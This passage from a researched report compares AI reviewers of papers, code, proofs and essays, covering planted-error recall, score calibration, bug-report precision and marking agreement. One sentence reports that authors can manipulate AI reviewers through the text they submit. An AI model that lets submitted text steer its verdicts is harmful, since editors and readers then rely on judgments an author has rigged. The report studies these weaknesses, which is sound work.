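The researchers also ran the models inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. This raised GPT-5.5's recall to 71.6%, somewhat above the 64% that the AAAI-26 system reached on different errors. The improvement depended on the kind of error:

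| Planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67% | 85% |
| False claim | 67% | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60% | 70% |
| Small change to the mathematics | 46% | 47% |

A running summary helps when the evidence against a claim is several pages away, but it does little for a flipped sign or a wrong subscript, because the equation itself contains everything the model needs. The answer key may partly explain the low figure in the last row, since changed numbers were one of the two places where the hand check found most of the doubtful errors.

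AI reviewers are also weak at noticing missing information. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors escaped every system he tried, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, he removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the analysis plan, made in advance) and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. No system pointed out the omission. Without this information, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

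This is consistent with the expert ratings of AI reviews, even though a common mistake there was to claim that a paper lacked something it contained. A model can overlook a passage in a long document and also fail to ask for one that ought to be there. Unlike a contradiction, a deletion leaves no conflicting evidence in the text, so the reviewer has to know what such a paper normally includes. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask for the missing material, but he says he did not check all 100 errors by hand, so a few may be unfair.

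Models from the same period can differ widely in how many errors they catch. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models current in October 2026, two proprietary and two open-weight, found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

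Human reviewers miss planted errors too. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites earlier research in which reviewers of medical trials found 3 of 9 serious errors, and 16% found none. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. These reviewers saw different papers and errors, so the figures can't show who is better, but they suggest that finding 60% of planted errors would be unusual for a person.

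### Reading closely before reviewing

A reviewer that misses a contradiction in a paper's main claim has failed more badly than one that misses a wrong setting in an appendix. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a test that accounts for this. They started with 257 papers from AI conferences and had Gemini 2.5 Pro link each paper's claims to the evidence, methods and details that supported them. They then counted the links between each item and a main claim. A contradiction in a main claim has distance 0, and one in a minor detail may be six or seven links away. The final test had 1,164 contradictions, each in its own copy of a paper.

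Teo and colleagues' review system has Claude Sonnet 4 go over a paper's main text in three passes. The model writes an outline in the first pass. In the second, it reads in detail, adds evidence to its notes and looks for weak assumptions and gaps, and in the third it writes the review. Teo and colleagues generated four reviews of each paper and counted a contradiction as found if any of the four identified it. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best existing system they compared it with. Recall generally fell with distance from the main claims, where errors matter most.

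Part of that advantage came from the model. The existing systems ran on versions of GPT, and one of them improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4. The three passes added another large gain. Awkward wording may also have made the planted contradictions easier to detect. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. However, the reported recall may be slightly too low, because the model judge recognized only 86.8% of the system's correct detections in a check.

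### Errors that authors made themselves

Teo and colleagues also tested their system on papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv with a note explaining the problem. It did far worse on these, with reviews that matched the stated reason in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% under a looser rule that accepted a similar concern. The existing systems scored between 2% and 9% under the strict rule.

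One case shows why the rule matters. The authors had withdrawn their paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9, a step in a longer proof. The review said the paper had not convincingly established Lemmas 7 and 9, and singled out the algorithm in Lemma 9. The judge did not count this as an exact match. The comment was useful because it would have directed an author to the right lemma, but it did not identify the flaw. A reviewer who doubts every difficult lemma will sometimes doubt a flawed one by chance.

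*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports much better results on SPOT, a collection of real errors that *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced. Each error was confirmed by an author's acknowledgment or a retraction notice. The Google test used only the faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, a total of 29 errors in 26 papers. A single call to a model found more than half of them, while the best original result on SPOT was 21.1%. The paper concludes that one automated call per arXiv submission would have caught most of these errors before the papers were posted.

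That conclusion rests on only 29 errors, so a few lucky hits change the percentage noticeably. Retraction notices are public, so a recent model may have learned about some of the errors in training. A screening service would also have to read many sound papers, and authors would soon ignore it if it raised false alarms about most of them. The answer key also has gaps, because a notice may list one error and leave out others. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* recommends that experts check what the models flag.

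The gap between 16% and more than half probably has several causes. Claude Sonnet 4 is an older model, and Teo and colleagues had designed their system for machine-learning conferences, but most of the withdrawn papers came from theoretical mathematics and physics. The task may matter as much, because their system had to write a full review with strengths, questions and a score, whereas a model that only has to verify proofs can use all its reasoning for that. Alharbi's result with the verification instruction also suggests that the task matters.

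Some errors don't show in the paper itself. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden methodological failures in automated research systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. With the files from the research process, accuracy rose to 81.5%. An AI reviewer is therefore more likely to find mistakes in an analysis if the author supplies the code and data as well as the draft.

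### Why a second and third reviewer add less than expected

One way to address low recall is to ask several models. Suppose three reviewers each find 22.2% of the errors, the rate that Alharbi's models reached with the verification instruction. If the reviewers are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is (1 − 0.222)³ ≈ 0.47, so together they find about 53% of the errors.

Real reviewers are not independent, because some errors are harder for all of them. Suppose a quarter of the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 80% of those, while the rest are hard and each reviewer finds 3%. Each reviewer's overall recall is still about 22%:

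0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.03 ≈ 0.22

Three such reviewers will find 99% of the easy errors between them, but only 9% of the hard ones:

0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.09 ≈ 0.31

Together, the three reviewers find 31% of the errors instead of 53%, even though each one finds as many as before. The second and third mostly find errors that the first had already found.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tested six models in OpenAIReview, and each found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. Together they found 83.3%, whereas they would have found over 99% if they had been independent. Combining them was still useful, adding 11.7 points over GPT-5.5 alone, but all six missed about one error in six. Some of those missed errors may not belong in the answer key, since the hand check found 7 doubtful entries in 40. The models' shared blind spots could therefore be smaller than the figures suggest.

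Using different models catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. When Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors. Combining the results of the different general-purpose models raised the total to 91 of 100, and adding two commercial review tools raised it to 93. One of those tools, Refine.ink, cost about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents and found more errors on its own.

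### Generous scores and harsh verdicts

Alharbi's models gave almost every paper a good score. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to papers the conference clearly rejected, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted. Working from the text alone, the two models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. When Qwen was also given the figures, its averages rose to between 7.5 and 8.1. A 7 from either model is almost no help in judging a paper, because a clearly rejected paper would have received about the same score.

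Hamroun found the opposite. The four models reviewed the 200 articles in their original form and recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%), although all the articles had already passed review at leading journals.

The choice of papers explains some of the contrast. Alharbi's set included many weak papers, where a model could be too generous, while Hamroun's contained papers that editors had accepted. A model that gave every paper the same middling verdict would look too generous in the first study and too harsh in the second. A model may also have learned to end journal reviews by asking for major revisions, because reviewers routinely do so, even for papers that the journal later publishes. Some of these requests may have been reasonable, since accepted papers can still have faults.

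But Hamroun's models all reviewed the same articles, so the articles can't account for the differences in verdicts. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for 100%. The second model's verdicts are useless for telling papers apart, even if its criticisms are sound.

Models differ in strictness even when they work from a checklist. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* had three models check published trials against CONSORT, a list of what a report of a randomized trial should contain. On average, ChatGPT-4o rated the trials 80.8% compliant, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. Instructions can shift scores just as far. When one model was asked to be the most critical reviewer on the committee, most of its 8s became 6s.

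Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, kept the instructions and papers the same and changed only the model. They used 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on matched topics. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as oral presentations, which the conference reserves for a small number of papers. The table gives the median scores:

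| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none could distinguish papers accepted as posters from those accepted as oral presentations. Gemini scored the oral papers higher than human reviewers had, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored them lower. Gemini typically gave rejected papers a 6, the score that GPT-5.4 and Claude typically gave accepted ones.

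The human scores have an unfair advantage here, since the conference used them to make its decisions, but the models may have had one too. Alharbi found that the public version of an accepted ICLR paper is almost always the final one, revised after review, while the public version of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers saw. If the models were given the public versions, part of the difference between their scores for accepted and rejected papers could come from the revisions.

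*LLM-REVal* (2025), in a version updated with newer models, suggests that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts rate them as highly as other papers. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers through the text they submit. Teo and colleagues confirmed this in their tests, and Ananya (2026) reports it in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

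### Ranking papers instead of rating them

Two models can be equally strict and still disagree about individual papers, so subtracting a couple of points from every Gemini score would correct only for the difference in strictness. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave 276 finance papers almost identical average scores, 81.92 and 81.93, but GPT-5 scored 57.6% of the papers higher than GPT-4o did and 40.6% lower.

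Models seem to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones better when asked where a paper stands among others than when asked to rate it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared models' ratings of ICLR 2026 papers with the percentiles they assigned. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper comes out above a randomly chosen rejected one, for which random guessing would score 0.50. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 with ratings and 0.72 with percentiles, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.49 and 0.66, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.84 and 0.92. One likely reason is that ratings cluster on a few values, while percentiles allow finer distinctions. However, the conference had already published its decisions, so the models could have learned some of them in training.

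Papers submitted to ICLR 2027 are a cleaner test, because the conference had not yet decided on them. For each paper, the researchers compared both the model's percentile and one human reviewer's rating with the average rating of two other human reviewers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the papers were ranked in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44 on 99 papers, compared with 0.23 for the single human reviewer. On another 119 papers, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.32 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the single human reviewer.

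A recent model can predict what other reviewers will think of a paper better than another human reviewer can. This is a low standard, because human reviewers agree so little. Across all 36,464 active submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Some of the human reviewers may also have used models, which would make a model's opinion look closer to theirs.

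The number of comments a model makes can suggest which of two papers is weaker, even when the model gives no scores. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, although nobody had asked it to judge quality. These were easy pairs, such as a highly cited paper and a rejected paper that no other venue had published. The figure fell to 66% when papers the conference had chosen for an award or a talk were paired with randomly chosen rejected ones. All of the papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so GPT-5.5 may have recognized the famous ones.

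As with criticisms, two models agree on scores more closely than two human reviewers do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared scores for 60 ICLR papers and found a correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.14 between human reviewers. GPT-5.1's correlation with human scores was 0.26 and Claude's was 0.12, which could be chance in so small a sample. The two models probably share preferences that the human reviewers do not, because if they were simply better at judging quality, they should also agree more with the humans.

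## Code and proofs, where a criticism can be tested

Specialists who disagree about a criticism of a paper often have no way to settle it. A criticism of a computer program is easier to settle, because someone can run the program and see whether it goes wrong. Mathematicians can similarly test a proof with a proof checker, software that verifies every step. In a large test from October 2026, about 85% of the bugs that AI models reported were real, although few were bugs that the programmers went on to fix.

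### From a comment to a test

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wanted a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with the name of that folder. An AI reviewer objected that this was insecure, because an attacker could use a folder with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file).

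A programmer can turn each objection into a test. For the first, they put a file in a folder called `/safedir-old` and call the function to open it. The function should reject the path, but it opens the file because the path starts with "/safedir". The test fails, which confirms the bug. If the code had compared the path with "/safedir/", with the final slash, the function would have rejected it and this objection would have been wrong.

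For the second objection, the programmer puts a link inside `/safedir` that leads to a file somewhere else. The reviewer also suggested a fix, a Python function that compares whole folder names instead of characters, so the programmer can run both tests on that too. Unless the code first works out where links lead, these are the results:

| Test | Original code | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| File in `/safedir-old` | Opens it (bug) | Refuses |
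| Link in `/safedir` to an outside file | Opens it (bug) | Opens it (bug) |

The criticism was right on both points, but the fix solves only one of the two problems. Someone who read the comment without testing it could easily have missed this.

Some systems now require this kind of evidence. *TestJack* (2026) instructs an auditing model to back every claim with something checkable, such as a script whose output contradicts the specification. But a test can also fail because the test is wrong. *ReProAgent* (2026), which writes tests from bug reports, therefore compares each failing test with the report and the program's output before accepting it.

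A sound test can show that a program now behaves differently, but it may not settle whether the new behavior is a fault, because the programmer may have intended it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes how engineers examined 600 failures flagged by automatically generated tests, looking for patterns among the false alarms. When a failure looked real, they asked the programmer who had made the change.

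### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to train a model specifically to review code. It was a version of GPT-4 trained mostly on programs with planted bugs. OpenAI paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers could run an AI critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to make sure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs wouldn't be too easy to find.

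The programmers then ranked several AI critiques of the altered code, comparing them with their own description of the bug. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings. OpenAI used its scores to train CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning, to write more of the critiques that the programmers would probably have preferred. The planted bugs were important because raters agreed more when they knew what a good critique should find. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

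CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each task and could run the code. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. But the models reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints more often than the humans did.

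A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an imaginary one. OpenAI built a way to adjust this balance. For each program, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of passages criticized.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, mostly by deleting comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The programs were short, however, and the rate of invented bugs is partly a matter of opinion because contractors judged the critiques by reading them.

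### Why OpenAI chose precision

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI now uses on its own code and offers to customers as part of Codex, its coding system. Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw little more than the change under review.

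OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to raise precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 15 because the developer trusts the tool less. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 30 − 10 − 7.5 = 12.5 minutes on average. At 25%, the result is 15 − 10 − 11.25 = −6.25 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. If catching the problem would save only 5 minutes, even a comment that is certainly correct loses time, so a reviewer may do better to ignore typos.

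OpenAI tolerates more false alarms when no person reads the comments, as when it uses automated checks to train models that write code. Those checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible.

Authors at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share of comments that are correct may differ, because an author may skip a valid comment that isn't worth the effort. Authors often make the change with help from Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, so a mistaken comment could lead to a needless change without anyone noticing. Trębacz and colleagues are more worried that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. That mistake is more dangerous with a reviewer tuned for precision, because it leaves out less certain findings.

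### What developers do with the comments

The largest field study here, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 54,713 AI comments on proposed changes to 341 popular Python projects outside OpenAI. Developers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex.

"Resolved" is a loose measure of whether a developer accepted a comment, because developers can close a discussion without changing any code, or accept a comment and leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 open discussions and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them. They also cite an earlier study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of AI comments went unresolved, so the resolution rate seems to vary a lot with the tool and the setting.

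Developers most often turned down a comment because the code was meant to work that way, as in 112 of the 470 discussions. In one, the AI reviewer wanted the program to handle a situation in which the developers wanted it to stop with an error. The suggestion was plainly incorrect in 67 discussions, and in another 12 the reviewer had overlooked an existing fix. One developer pointed out that the supposedly missing check was four lines above. AI reviews of papers contain similar mistakes. Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, though, so their reasons for ignoring most of them are unknown.

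Many of these problems arise because the model lacks knowledge that isn't in the code under review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed incorrect comments on unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% on code or documentation outside the proposed change. More of them, 54%, said AI comments were incomplete at least half the time, and 53% reported comments that were too long or complicated.

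Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included a code change they could apply directly. Including a change makes a comment easier to act on without making the criticism more likely to be right.

False alarms also take up a larger share of the comments when the code is good. Suppose an AI reviewer rejects 85% of faulty functions and 5% of correct ones, and reviews 1,000 functions:

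| Faulty functions | Faulty ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 255 | 35 | 12% |
| 100 | 85 | 45 | 35% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, but a much larger share of its rejections will be wrong for a developer who writes fewer bugs. These invented rates closely match the estimates in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which tested six AI reviewers on short functions. For reviewers that had to give an explanation and a fix with their verdict, the paper estimates that 12.1% of rejections would be wrong if 30% of the functions were faulty, and 34.7% if 10% were. These estimates rise to 27.3% and 59.2% under a second set of labels for which functions were correct.

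### Real bugs that nobody fixes

Scoring AI reviewers against what human reviewers did is one way to avoid arguments about correctness. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned 481 comments by human reviewers into tests. A coding model revises the program using the AI reviewer's comments. The AI reviewer gets credit if the revised program passes the tests, so it gets none for a valid comment that no human made.

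Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, show how much such a rule can leave out. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and collected 2,457 existing bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old versions for bugs. No model found more than 20.8% of the collected bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of them.

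Paina and colleagues also had a panel of four of the same ten models try to reproduce a sample of the reported bugs with a working demonstration. The panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched the list and 84% of those that didn't. Counting only matches as correct would have made more than nine in ten reports false alarms. People who graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 cases where both reached a conclusion. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did worse than the others, with 64% to 73% of their reports confirmed.

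Part of the mismatch arises because maintainers are still finding and fixing old bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect bug finder would have had a precision of only 26% to 47% on their list. They also estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs the models reported would stay unfixed for at least a decade.

The models also report different kinds of bugs from the ones maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic and faulty comparisons made up 19% of the models' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. The maintainers' fixes more often dealt with programs that couldn't handle input they were supposed to accept. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to notice failures when they use a program, while models find subtle errors in its logic. Those errors can be real without ever causing users a problem.

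The trade-off between recall and precision seen in CriticGPT was much weaker here. More reasoning time raised GPT-5.6 Luna's recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, while its precision stayed around 7%. Dividing the work helped even more: a model asked to check a whole project in one session found less than 1% of the listed bugs, and splitting the project into small groups of files raised recall about tenfold.

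### Security reports at scale

Security flaws are the largest test so far of what happens when AI criticisms arrive faster than people can check them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic reports some of the findings to maintainers itself and lists them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, summarizes a count by the security company VulnCheck. On November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 findings in total, of which 7,349 were in the ledger:

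| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the number of fixes "a staggering failure". The number is a poor result for anyone hoping for safer software, but it is weak evidence of how many findings are correct, because someone has to confirm each finding before a maintainer can reproduce it, write a fix and release it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand.

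The ledger also misses some fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair their own software, those repairs never appear in the ledger. Many of the duplicates are probably real flaws too, since VulnCheck attributes them to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending.

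Maintainers' verdicts are better evidence. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos early in the project. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, Stenberg had assessed 25 of the 34 reports in a later batch. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed 6, all of low severity.

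This is far below the 94.2% true-positive rate that Anthropic gives for its findings. One likely reason is that Anthropic now offers maintainers a scanner whose findings they check themselves, and VulnCheck links the later curl reports to this service. Without a person to filter the findings first, more mistakes should get through. Some of the rejected reports may also describe real bugs that an attacker couldn't use. And curl is one project, so its rate may not be typical.

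AI models also exaggerate how serious flaws are. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This matters because maintainers use severity to decide what to look at first.

Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models, but says they now get high-quality reports. Stenberg's results suggest that at least some maintainers still have to sort through many bad reports. Safely dismissing a false security report takes time, because someone who knows the code well has to investigate it first.

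### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematician can translate a published proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. If the proof has a gap, the translator gets stuck there. This doesn't yet show that the paper is wrong, because the translator may have missed something obvious. To settle the matter, someone has to fill the gap or find a counterexample.

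Suppose a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. This holds for n = 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The author can correct the claim by restricting it to n less than 40. If the rest of the paper uses only those values, the main result still holds.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes this kind of checking applied to the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors found in the published work were small, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

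The most serious error was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it a different way. An ordinary reviewer might have noticed the faulty argument, but could not have been nearly as sure that the rest of the classification proof worked without it.

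Lean guarantees that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to check that this is the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it.

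For the classification, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Reading them is a big job, but far smaller than reading 43.1 million lines. According to Xena, the successful proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false, and the proof would then have failed.

Lean code released with a paper may check only part of the paper's argument. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume it.

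Checking a theorem also doesn't check everything in the papers behind it. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared Anthropic's proof with the papers it cites and found that some of the proof's intermediate results covered only the special cases it needed. An error elsewhere in one of those papers could therefore go unnoticed, although Asher found none.

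### AI feedback on proofs at STOC 2026

Few authors translate their proofs into Lean, so most AI criticism of proofs still comes as ordinary comments that the author has to check. In November 2025, Google offered such comments to authors preparing submissions to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that researchers opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial.

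*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* describes a tool that divides a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the hard ones. It then merges the results and searches the web to catch made-up papers and theorems. The paper also explains why the tool doesn't just review each paper many times. If each review raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error, ten reviews leave the author with about 100 issues to check and only a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance that the error is among them.

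With this approach, the full system found 89.7% of the 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers discussed earlier, while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2%. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, while the full system constructed a counterexample to the main theorem. A counterexample is especially useful to an author, who can check it without trusting the rest of the review.

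Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said that the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and had to change or add seven or eight pages. At ICML, a machine-learning conference where Google ran a similar trial, 35.4% of 733 respondents reported a substantial gap. The survey was voluntary, and authors for whom the tool had worked well may have been more likely to answer.

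Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and one of the most frequent complaints was that the tool wrongly called a proof incorrect. Yet 97% said they would use it again. This makes sense under OpenAI's formula, even though OpenAI drew the opposite lesson about precision. A fatal error in a proof can waste months of an author's work, so finding one is worth the time spent checking several false objections. A developer who gets comments on every small change has much less to gain from each one.

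## Essays and other writing, where readers disagree

When a student asks an AI reviewer about an essay, the answer may contain a mark, a list of mistakes and opinions about the writing. A mark is reliable if it is close to what trained markers would give. A claimed mistake, such as a misquotation, a contradiction or a verb in the wrong tense, is either real or not, so precision and recall apply as they do to bug reports. An opinion, such as that the opening is slow, has no correct answer to check it against. Opinions can still be unreliable if writers can't use the advice or if the opinions change when the model is told who wrote the text.

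Most models agree with human markers less than the markers agree with each other, although the newest models may have caught up. The models' comments seem more useful than their marks. In two trials from 2026, students who got feedback from an AI, or from teaching assistants using one, revised their essays at least as well as students who got ordinary feedback.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The share of essays on which a model and a marker roughly agree can be misleading. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 22 models mark essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. The open-weight models came within one mark of the human score on 82% to 95% of the essays. But 85% of the essays had a human score of 2, 3 or 4, so a model that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would have come within one mark on 85% of them.

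Correlation has a different weakness. A model that gives every essay one mark too many correlates perfectly with the human marker. Researchers therefore usually prefer quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use where they can in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. It compares the gaps between the two marks for each essay with the gaps that would result from pairing the marks at random:

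QWK = 1 − (average squared gap on the same essay) / (average squared gap between randomly paired marks)

As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. Because the formula squares the gaps, being two marks out counts four times as much as being one mark out. Here are two invented models marking the same four essays:

| Essay | Human | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
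| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Model A marks every essay one mark too high, so its average squared gap from the human marks is 1. Pairing each human mark with each of Model A's marks gives an average squared gap of 5, so its QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Model B is one mark out on two essays and right on the others, for an average of 0.5. The same pairing for Model B averages only 2.5, because its marks are closer together, so its QWK is 1 − 0.5/2.5, which is also 0.8. Both models' marks also correlate perfectly with the human marks. Subtracting one mark from every essay would correct Model A, but Model B is harder to fix because it overrates the worst essay and underrates the best.

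### How closely models match human markers

Test developers generally want a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.70 before they use automated marks. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found values from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not calculate an average, because the studies reported agreement in such different ways. About half the studies used GPT-4.

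Two studies from late 2026 cover newer models. Rangel and Davalos gave 18 open-weight models the same 1,000 essays and the same instructions, and tested four Claude models on the first 50. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked for students' degrees. They used 153 to choose each model's instructions and tested the models on the other 608.

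| Essays | Model | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 American school essays | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model | 0.60 |
| 1,000 American school essays | Median open-weight model | 0.48 |
| First 50 of these essays | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 |
| First 50 of these essays | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.73 |
| 106 Cambridge assignments | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 |
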